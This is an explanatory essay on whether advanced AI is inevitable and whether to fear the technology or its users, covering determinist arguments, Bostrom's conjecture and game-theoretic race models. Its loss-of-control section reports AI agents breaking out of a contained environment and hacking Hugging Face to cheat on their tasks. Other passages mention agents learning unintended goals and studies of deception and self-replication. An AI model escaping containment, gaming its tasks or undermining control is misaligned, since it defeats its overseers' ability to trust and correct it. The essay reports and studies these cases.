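# Is AI inevitable, and should we fear the technology or the people who use it?

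## The claims about AI's inevitability and danger, and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do work that ordinarily takes human intelligence, such as translating, programming or planning. People disagree about whether advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone decides, or whether governments, companies and voters could still refuse it. They also disagree about what to fear. Some think AI itself is dangerous, while others think people should instead worry about those who build and use it. A legislator who believes that nothing can stop the technology will not try to stop it, however dangerous she thinks it is. If she thinks the danger comes from criminals or monopolists, she will write a different law than if she thinks it comes from the machine.

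Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the current concern is about AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, for example by running code, using websites or handing tasks to other agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which over 100 experts contributed, said in February that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Such figures go out of date quickly, and as of December 2026 the leading agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer.

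Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody has announced building it. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines more intelligent than itself. Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control (quoted by the economist Michael Roberts in *AI: heading for the Holy Grail?*, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a nearer milestone, a system that matches or surpasses people on almost all cognitive tasks.

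### Four claims inside "AI is inevitable"

To call a given kind of AI inevitable is to claim that it will arrive whatever people now choose. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that experts who disagree about AI's future disagree mostly about history and how technology changes, and much less about the technology itself. They separate whether non-biological intelligence is possible from when it is predicted to arrive and how progress unfolds. Policy discussions need to distinguish four meanings of "inevitable".

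The most modest claim is that advanced AI is possible in principle. In *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that the brain is a complex machine whose existence proves that some level of intelligence is possible. He is confident that people will be able to build AI smarter than themselves, but far less sure about AI that is vastly smarter. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn reject even the claim that advanced AI is possible in principle, because they consider intelligence a product of biological evolution.

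People easily move from the claim that AI can be built to the stronger claim that someone will eventually build it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says of AI employees, "If it can be done, it will be done." In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin sees a "collective fatalism" of this kind across the AI industry.

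Dated inevitability adds a deadline, such as superintelligence arriving within ten years whatever anyone does. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, calls this being "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, and he thinks the claim is false for both AGI in five years and superintelligence in ten. He objects to using "inevitable" without a date because the word then covers the entire future, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. People then argue that because machines will probably outthink humans a million years from now, humans might as well build superintelligence today, but the fact that something will happen eventually is not a reason to bring it about now.

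The last claim is that AI's form and uses are inevitable, as well as its arrival. The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes close to this view: he expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse in the mid-2040s and, as Fisher and Severini report, calls this humanity's "destiny". That is an extreme case of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The Substack writer jodi7768 challenges this view in *The inevitability fetish*, asking whether Facebook was inevitable, and whether graphics cards for video games had to lead to deep learning and then to a drive to scale it up as fast as possible.

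To show how the claims relate, let *T* be the year someone first builds the AI in question (infinite if nobody ever does), and let *p* be any policy people could actually adopt.

- Possibility: the laws of nature allow a finite *T*.
- Eventual inevitability: P(*T* < ∞ | *p*) is close to 1 for every *p*.
- Dated inevitability: P(*T* ≤ *D* | *p*) is close to 1 for every *p*, where *D* is the deadline.
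- Fixed form: given that the AI arrives, the probabilities of its various designs, owners and uses are the same for every *p*.

Dated inevitability implies eventual inevitability, which implies possibility, but the reverse implications don't hold. Fixed form is independent of the date. A confident forecast is not by itself an inevitability claim, because inevitability must hold for every policy *p*. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 90% chance by 2036 is averaging over the policies he expects governments to adopt. He can consistently believe that some other policy, which he thinks unlikely, would cut the chance to 10%.

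Showing that superintelligence is possible does not settle whether policy can stop it, since people leave many possible things unbuilt. If someone will build it eventually, a permanent ban would eventually fail, but laws could still delay it by decades and influence who builds it and with what safeguards. Under dated inevitability, no ban or pause could push its arrival past the deadline, though one might still change when it arrives within the period. Rules on testing, ownership and use would still matter. Those rules would make no difference only if dated inevitability and fixed form were both true, and even then governments could prepare for the effects, as they do for earthquakes. Bengio and colleagues list stockpiling vaccines and screening DNA orders among such preparations. Anyone who argues that AI policy is pointless must therefore establish both of these claims, which are the most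 demanding ones, and evidence that superintelligence is possible, or likely someday, is not enough to do so.

### Misuse, accidents, misalignment, loss of control and structural risk

The phrase "danger from AI" is also loose. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) divides the risks in a way that many people in AI policy still use. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with AI. Martin gives a current example, in which the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that users had tried to get its model Claude to help with research that could aid in building bioweapons. An accident is harm caused by an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something.

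Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or institutions rather than from a single wrongdoer or malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables helped to start and widen the war by forcing governments to decide quickly between full mobilisation and none, even though the trains ran as designed.

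The same event can belong under more than one heading. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who might cut the project. The crash was therefore an accident with a structural cause. Negligence is also hard to classify. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, placed negligent catastrophes between accident and misuse, since nobody intends them. The researcher Rohin Shah answered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

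Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one the researchers intended.

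Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It differs from misalignment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but people may also keep control of a misaligned one if their safeguards are good enough. Uuk and colleagues apply the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. Bengio and colleagues use it more strictly, only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

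The best-known recent example came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Martin writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". He is plainly right by the looser definition of losing control, but the escape alone does not settle whether he is right by the stricter one.

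### Three questions about fear

People who call fear of AI rational, or irrational, may be answering any of three questions.

One question is whether the danger is real. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues break this down into whether AI systems will be capable of undermining human control, whether they will have a propensity to do so, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity. Experts disagree on all three points, and some consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss such outcomes. The investor Marc Andreessen denies that AI has such a propensity. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he wrote in a 2023 manifesto (quoted in Fortune, 2023). His argument addresses only danger from the machine's own behaviour, not misuse or structural risk.

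Another is whether the fear is proportionate, which depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If he is right, very great fear is proportionate. Andreessen's essay, published by his firm a16z, calls the public mood a "moral panic" of the kind that greeted electric lighting, cars and radio. Fear is fitting when its object is as dangerous as the fearful person takes it to be, whatever caused the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has attributed his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed", according to Fisher and Severini. That may explain why he worries, but it isn't evidence that he worries too much.

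Even when fear of AI is warranted, it can lead to harmful action. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first, so a government that fears a rival's AI may speed up the development it is afraid of. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in testing, and advise against both dismissal and short-term alarm.

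### Four combinations of view

People disagree about whether anyone can stop advanced AI, and about whether the danger lies mainly in the technology or in people. All four combinations of these views have defenders.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the technology is the danger and that governments can stop it. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of their book, they fear an indifferent machine more than any person who might misuse it, and want all AI research halted and powerful computers monitored. In *AI is not inevitable*, the founder of the campaign group Evitable similarly proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and calls the barriers "political, not technical".

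A pseudonymous forum user, random developer, supports a halt but still expects people to build superintelligence eventually and lose control of it. The user considers the halt worthwhile because ten more years for everyone alive comes to about 80 billion years of human life.

Andreessen holds that the danger comes from people and that the technology can no longer be contained. The Daily Maverick summarises him as saying that AI is a tool, that good and bad people have always used tools, and that the code, papers and instructional videos are already in circulation. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him as saying that the greatest risk is that China, rather than the West, achieves dominance in AI.

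James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, also focuses on people, but he regards inevitability as a story told by technology "prophets," who also claim that only they can keep humanity safe from what they make. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, in *How AI Fails Us*, similarly object that the dominant vision of AI concentrates power in an engineering elite, and point to a long tradition of building computers to help people cooperate instead.

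These people contradict each other less than the four-way division suggests. Andreessen is talking about AI that exists, while Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about superintelligence, which nobody has shown to exist. The forum user accepts that AI is inevitable eventually but not that it is inevitable by a particular date, since they treat a ten-year delay as possible.

### Which evidence bears on which question

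Evidence about whether advanced AI is possible comes from physics, neuroscience and the record of AI progress. Whether it must come, and by when, depends on what it costs to build, how many organisations could build it, and whether rivals can make and verify agreements. The conclusions of formal models of AI races are only as reliable as the incentives they assume. Restraint means deciding to delay, limit or give up a technology that would have brought some benefit to those who pursued it. Historical cases of restraint refute the claim that people never hold back, but they cannot show that people will hold back from AI.

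Extrapolated curves are unreliable for predicting dates. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, projecting from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. More cautious forecasts can also be wrong. Fisher and Severini recount how Theodore Modis, a leading critic of exponential forecasts, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle around 72%; in the United States it has since passed 90%. People can also correctly predict a technology without knowing when it will arrive. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first test was six years away.

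Experiments, recorded incidents and theoretical arguments about systems that do not exist yet are the most important evidence on whether the danger is real. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of traits that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. None of the studies scored well on whether its results would apply to real deployment. That may never improve for the most dangerous traits, because no responsible researcher would test them under realistic conditions. Their evidence also covers systems only up to mid-2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an expert review from August 2026 that draws on newer studies, describes growing evidence of capabilities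 for undermining control, though these are not yet advanced enough to allow a loss of control.

Real-world incidents aren't open to the objection that laboratory conditions are artificial, but they are a poor guide to how often AI causes harm, since systematic data are scarce. Surveys measure what people fear and what they think is inevitable. They help show whether those fears are proportionate to the danger only when the answers are compared with independent evidence of it. The evidence on whether fear, or belief in inevitability, leads to useful action is what legislatures, governments and companies have done, and the reasons they gave at the time.

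## Arguments that AI cannot be stopped, and the replies

Most arguments that nobody can stop AI draw on technological determinism, which is much older than AI. Karl Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist, and Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, dates the modern debate from that remark. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form of determinism, in which technology determines social change, from a weaker one, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum has more weight. Marx's remark is about how machines change society, but to show that AI is inevitable, a determinist has to defend a different claim, that people have little say over which machines they get.

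### The argument from a fixed order of discovery

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend that claim. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, and they compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water gets to the bottom in the end. Their argument comes to this:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so inventions can come only in a certain order.
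2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention.
3. People cannot forgo a technology that brings quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute.
4. AI that replaces workers altogether has such advantages over AI that merely assists them.
5. Therefore people will build AI that automates nearly every job, whatever they now decide.

Barnett and colleagues argue that an invention follows quickly once it becomes possible, and they cite people who invented the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and neither knew of the other's work. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues think AI fits this pattern. They infer from the chip-maker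 Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Inventions do depend on earlier ones. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who describes his project in the magazine Asterisk, has mapped more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 links between them. But these dependencies only partly determine the order of invention. If three inventions all need the same earlier one but don't need each other, people can make them in any of six orders. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, gives an example that matters for AI: nobody has to invent cyberattacks before inventing the defences against them.

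Having the prerequisites for a technology doesn't determine when it will be invented either. Water clocks are at least 3,500 years old and blown glass about 2,000, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. As far as anyone can tell, people had what they needed for about thirteen centuries before making one. Fortier-Dubois doubts that anyone could use his map to predict the next big technology.

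Simultaneous invention also doesn't prove that AI cannot be stopped. If Bell had given up in 1875, Gray would probably have invented the telephone, so it did not depend on a single inventor. But Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law, and hoped for the same customers, so their example cannot show what would have happened if the country had banned telephones. A policy to stop AI, like such a ban, would act on all the inventors at once. Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out possible inventions that nobody made.

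Societies with no contact are better evidence of convergence, because they share neither laws nor markets. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and a tax bureaucracy that the Aztecs had developed on their own. Drago answers with cases where societies did not converge. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, and the Incas carried cargo on llamas. Some historians say these societies lacked suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody built anything so complex again for about 1,500 years.

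A determinist can argue that premodern societies are the wrong place to look for counterexamples. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner thought technical change was more contingent before capitalism because no "economic force field" guided it. *No True Scotland*, an essay on divergent technologies, quotes him and objects that such restrictions let determinists dismiss awkward cases as not truly technological civilisations. This is a fair objection to the broad claim that humanity builds roughly the same things in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. It is weaker against the claim about AI, because AI companies do work under intense commercial pressure, and premodern examples such as the Incas' llamas are little guide to how these companies behave.

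Much then depends on whether people can forgo a technology with overwhelming advantages. Barnett and colleagues admit that governments stopped human cloning and restrained nuclear power, but reply that nuclear power has good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to bring benefits. Drago calls this unfalsifiable because it counts a technology as decisive if people build it and not if they give it up. He is right about how the essay handles its examples, but the claim that people cannot forgo such technologies could be tested. The test, which Barnett and colleagues have not done, would be to rank technologies by their expected advantage, using only what people knew at the time, and then check which ones governments held back.

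Their case for full automation rests on the example of cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This is a good reason to think that automation, once it works, will scale better than assistance. But the law may not allow it, and economic influence can also determine which designs are adopted. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the use of electric motors rather than gas in household refrigerators to the power industry's influence over consumers. Drago hopes that AI built to assist people could follow the path of solar power, which could not compete at first but became cheap as production grew, though he admits he cannot guarantee it. Assistive AI would also have a harder time than solar power did, because the automated systems it competes with are improving too.

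Even if all the premises are true, they do not establish when automation will happen. Barnett and colleagues say that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and they want to hasten automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. Their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, which Drago takes as a sign that they do not believe their own thesis, since something inevitable needs no help. But a person can consistently believe that automation is inevitable and that people can change its timing. If they can, anyone who hastens it has made a choice and is responsible for it.

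*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply that accepts a good deal of determinism, adds that how an outcome comes about also matters. In its view, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

### Bostrom's conjecture and the yearly chance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful claim. His technological completion conjecture holds that if research and development do not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If superintelligence is possible and research continues, it follows that someone will eventually have it. The conjecture covers only capabilities, not the design of the technology or when it will arrive. Bostrom also advises slowing dangerous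 technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would be pointless if nobody could affect timing or order.

Either added premise could turn out false. Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom, in a 2009 paper, made the arrival of "posthumanity" conditional on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini also cite a 2020 estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which would slow progress unless spending kept rising. That estimate predates AI systems that do research themselves, so it is weak evidence about the coming decades. However, the condition that research must "effectively cease" is hard to meet, because a treaty against superintelligence alone would leave most science running. On Bostrom's conjecture, such a treaty would eventually fail, but the conjecture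 sets no time limit and is compatible with the treaty lasting thirty years or three thousand.

A simple calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that each year, if nobody has built superintelligence yet, somebody has the same chance *q* of building it. The chance that it exists within *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Chance each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Average wait |
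|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 5 years |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 20 years |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 200 years |

A policy that cut the yearly chance from 20% to 5% would hardly change the outcome over a century. But it would make the event unlikely, rather than likely, within the next decade, and would give people fifteen more years on average to prepare.

The near-certainty over a century also depends on the yearly chance staying constant. If it began at 5% and halved every decade, perhaps because governments got better at enforcing a ban, the chance that anybody would ever build superintelligence would be about 64%. Somebody is certain to build it eventually only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. The yearly chance could also rise, since cheaper computing would let more organisations try.

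The example shows in numbers why Borretti objects to arguing from the distant future to the present. He also gives reasons to think policy could greatly change the yearly chance. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and says they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push it slightly forward. So few people can do the work, he adds, that they keep moving between the same employers. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks, and contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which even North Korea managed to build.

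Two is a low count, since Google also builds leading models and Borretti himself treats China as a competitor. His point still holds if the number is somewhat higher, because a government can inspect five companies almost as easily as two. But the number of leaders does not show how far behind the others are. If the others are only months behind, stopping the leaders alone would delay AI by only months, and a longer delay would require stopping the others too.

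### Competition that selects the adopters

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that does not require a fixed order of discovery, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies adopt different technologies, and some technologies make their users richer or stronger in war. Societies that refuse such a technology fall behind, then copy their rivals, become dependent on them or lose to them. Eventually, nearly every society that still has power uses the technology, even if no one ever wanted a world with it. Applied to AI, the argument is that the world will adopt it even if a country refuses.

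This is a better argument than the one from simultaneous invention, because it explains why a universal ban would be hard to maintain. Dafoe also limits it, since he thinks determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. Over centuries and across many societies, competition may cancel out the effects of local choices. But laws, movements and individual leaders can decide what people build in one country over ten years, which is the scale at which governments make AI policy.

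Selection is also slow and uneven. *Water Above the Ocean* points to the Amish, who still live without much modern technology in a rich industrial country. Rivals can also agree to compete less, although whether they would keep an agreement depends on payoffs and verification, which game-theoretic models of races try to capture. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Under Dafoe's mechanism, rivals may pressure people to go through, which Roland's image leaves out.

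The argument from competition is weakest for the most dangerous kind of AI. Competition favours what benefits the adopter, and a machine that destroyed its makers would benefit nobody. Borretti therefore expects China to cooperate. If Americans can understand why building superintelligence would be catastrophic, he says, so can the Chinese, and both have a selfish reason to hold back. His reasoning holds only if both governments believe superintelligence would be catastrophic, and experts disagree about whether it would. Also, if AI brings large gains for several years before anyone sees serious harm, competition will reward adopters during those years. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore a strong reason to expect useful AI to spread, but a much weaker reason to expect governments to build something they thought would kill them.

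### The appeal to thermodynamics and capital

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Its adherents argue from physics instead of human rivalry. They hold that matter tends to form structures that capture and use up free energy, that living things and civilisations are such structures, and that more intelligent civilisations do it better. They add that markets direct money to whatever works, and conclude that physics and capital together push towards greater intelligence and that resistance is futile.

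Earlier writers had similar ideas. *No True Scotland* quotes the philosopher Nick Land, who wrote of an Earth captured by a "technocapital singularity". According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil traces a steady growth of order from the Big Bang onwards and expects intelligence to "saturate" the universe.

The physics does not support the conclusion. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, but the law does not determine which structures will dissipate energy, or how soon. A forest fire uses up free energy quickly without any intelligence. *Water Above the Ocean* responds similarly to the metaphor of the stream, noting that water tends to run downhill, yet some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Borretti adds that the trends people cite as evidence that superintelligence is destined would equally support other futures, such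 as the uploading of human minds into computers.

Without the physics, this is the economic argument again. Investors look for the highest return, but laws on liability, tax and licensing help determine that return. Even if the universe did tend towards machine intelligence, it would not follow that anyone ought to help bring it about.

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

In the remaining argument, a company admits that it could stop but says that stopping would do no good, because a less careful rival would take its place. O'Sullivan lists the rivals that companies name: the Chinese, Meta with its open releases, or an unknown group that makes the next breakthrough. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called substantially slowing AI untenable. Anthropic presents itself as the safer developer.

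This argument excuses a company for building an AI system only if someone else is likely to build one otherwise. The other system must arrive about as soon, because otherwise the delay is a benefit, and it must be more dangerous than the company's. The company's work must also prevent the other system or make it safer, or else the world gets both.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily the excuse can fail. Suppose the careful company's system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and the careless rival's 15%. If the rival is certain to build whenever the company stays out, and the company's success would stop the rival, then building is safer, at 10% against 15%. But if the rival has only a 60% chance of succeeding, staying out carries a risk of 0.6 × 15%, or 9%, and is the safer choice. If both companies build and the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.85),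 or 23.5%, which is higher than the 15% risk if the careless company alone builds.

Building AI is safer than staying out only if *b* < *r* × *w*, where *b* is the total risk if the company builds, including the risk from any rival it fails to prevent; *r* is the chance that a rival builds if the company stays out; and *w* is the risk from that rival's system when it arrives. Delay lowers *w* if people use the time to make AI safer. Joining a race may also raise *b* by making rivals hurry.

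Some evidence suggests that the most important people are hard to replace. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly had to add another half a billion. A company does not offer that much to someone whose work a colleague could do just as soon. The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is stronger for an ordinary engineer, since another applicant can probably take the job.

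The claim that the others are worse deserves suspicion, because if each of two companies says it is more careful than the other, at least one is wrong. Both can still act on the claim, and O'Sullivan writes that "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness" when they do.

None of this shows that the argument always fails. *Water Above the Ocean* opposes a unilateral American halt and counts the lives that delay would lose, such as those that self-driving cars would save. But the writer also says that people who speed AI up should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity". A company that relies on the argument is making a bet about consequences, and it has to defend its estimates of *r*, *w* and *b*, which the claim that AI is inevitable does not supply.

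### How far the dispute is philosophical

Fisher and Severini, who trace disagreement about AI's future mainly to views of history, think that anyone who expects AGI to transform society soon must accept that non-biological intelligence is possible, that people could recognise it, that long-run history is a reliable guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Those who call the transformation inevitable must be sure of all four claims. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took that position in 1983, when he argued that people could be more certain of a technological singularity than of how it would come about. Fisher and Severini regard such certainty as a kind of faith.

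They find that seemingly neutral data show traces of the same faith. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised, and people who take AGI seriously are more likely to answer questions about it. The surveys may therefore have measured the beliefs that Bostrom wanted to avoid relying on.

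This is persuasive about claims covering centuries, and about inevitability itself, which no experiment can establish. But Fisher and Severini go too far in saying the answers to their questions are not open to scientific proof, at least where a claim has a date. Anyone can check in 2036 whether superintelligence exists. Until then, data on spending, computing power and what AI systems can do make some forecasts more credible than others. The dispute is more philosophical when the predicted date is further away.

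### Who gains from the forecast

O'Sullivan instead criticizes what he calls the "manufacture of inevitability", in which technology companies repeat a speculative forecast until it sounds certain, then use it to justify huge investment and light regulation. Researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. He thinks this repeatedly postponed date suits the industry, because it is close enough to attract money while still being far enough away to delay accountability.

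Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, by a technology ethicist, also says that AI companies have an obvious interest in seeming inevitable, because their income depends on people adopting AI. Warburton's *When tech bros predict the future boo loudly* quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that "predictions are often power plays".

An argument can be sound even if the people making it stand to gain from it. Mechanize needs engineers, but that has no bearing on whether Hall and Héroult discovered the same process in 1886. The critics have interests too. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building the kind of assistive AI he recommends. Self-interest also doesn't explain everyone who believes AI is inevitable. Borretti says that many AI safety researchers, perhaps most, accept that superintelligence is inevitable, and plenty of them are afraid of it.

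Motives matter when listeners have to take a claim on trust. If an executive says that his unreleased research makes superintelligence certain within five years, outsiders cannot check the claim and have good reason to discount it. O'Sullivan's history of failed predictions is stronger evidence than his account of motives, because it bears on whether such forecasts are reliable. Even so, a forecast that failed in 1965 can come true later. Borretti says that AI went in five years from systems that could barely string a sentence together to autonomous cybercrime, and earlier forecasters had no comparable progress to point to.

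### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about what people will do can change the outcome. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Economists and sociologists have found that some economic models similarly help to create the behaviour they describe.

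Belief in AI's inevitability could work the same way. Investors who think AGI is near fund it, and researchers join the companies where they expect the future to be made. O'Sullivan adds that governments hold back on regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies, and that other approaches to AI are left short of money and people. Borretti describes how the belief affects people who might otherwise object. An executive concludes that his company must get there first, and someone who works on safety looks for ways to make superintelligence go well and never considers campaigning to prevent it. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

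The belief that superintelligence is unstoppable could seem to confirm itself. Suppose the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given year is 20% when most powerful people think it is unstoppable, and 5% when most of them think they can stop it. The chance that it arrives within ten years is then 89% in the first case and 40% in the second. Believers would probably look right in the first case and doubters in the second, even though the cases differ only in what people believed. Superintelligence would not be inevitable within the decade in either case, because the outcome would depend on what people chose to do.

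The comparison with a bank run has limits. Withdrawals alone can ruin a bank, but companies and governments could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a method that turns out not to work. A prophecy can also provoke people to prevent it. Jedlička criticises scenarios in which society drifts towards disaster without serious opposition, and expects that anticipation of advanced AI will itself cause conflict and resistance. Executives who keep telling the public that superintelligence is inevitable may attract engineers and investors, but they may also provoke other people to try to stop them.

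## Models of AI races and agreements to pause

Dafoe's argument concerns a country that refuses a powerful technology while its rivals adopt it. It doesn't address what would happen if the country and its rivals all refused it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can help identify conditions under which two rivals could stop together and neither would gain by cheating.

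### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose that governments A and B can each restrain their AI companies or let them race. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first in each cell and B's second. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If government B holds back, government A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each government gains by breaking its own.

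In a stag hunt, whose name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, the payoff for racing alone is 3 instead of 5:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by restraining if B restrains, and by racing if B races. Joint restraint and joint racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither government can gain by changing its choice alone. A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above two thirds.

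Whether Washington and Beijing are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what each thinks it would win by racing alone. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance is in a prisoner's dilemma. One that expects superintelligence to destroy its makers is in something closer to a stag hunt, and Borretti hopes both governments will come to expect this. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable freeze that includes China. He rates the chances as "very low" but thinks "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). These statements fit a stag hunt, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same in public, so they don't reveal which game it is.

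Inspections can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose B detects secret racing by A in time with probability *d*, and then races too, so that both end up with 2. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating is then worth 5 − 3*d* to A on average. When *d* is above one third, this is less than the 4 A gets if both sides pause, so inspectors can deter cheating without catching every case.

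### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started the formal literature on AI races. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI, and none can stay out. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

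A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

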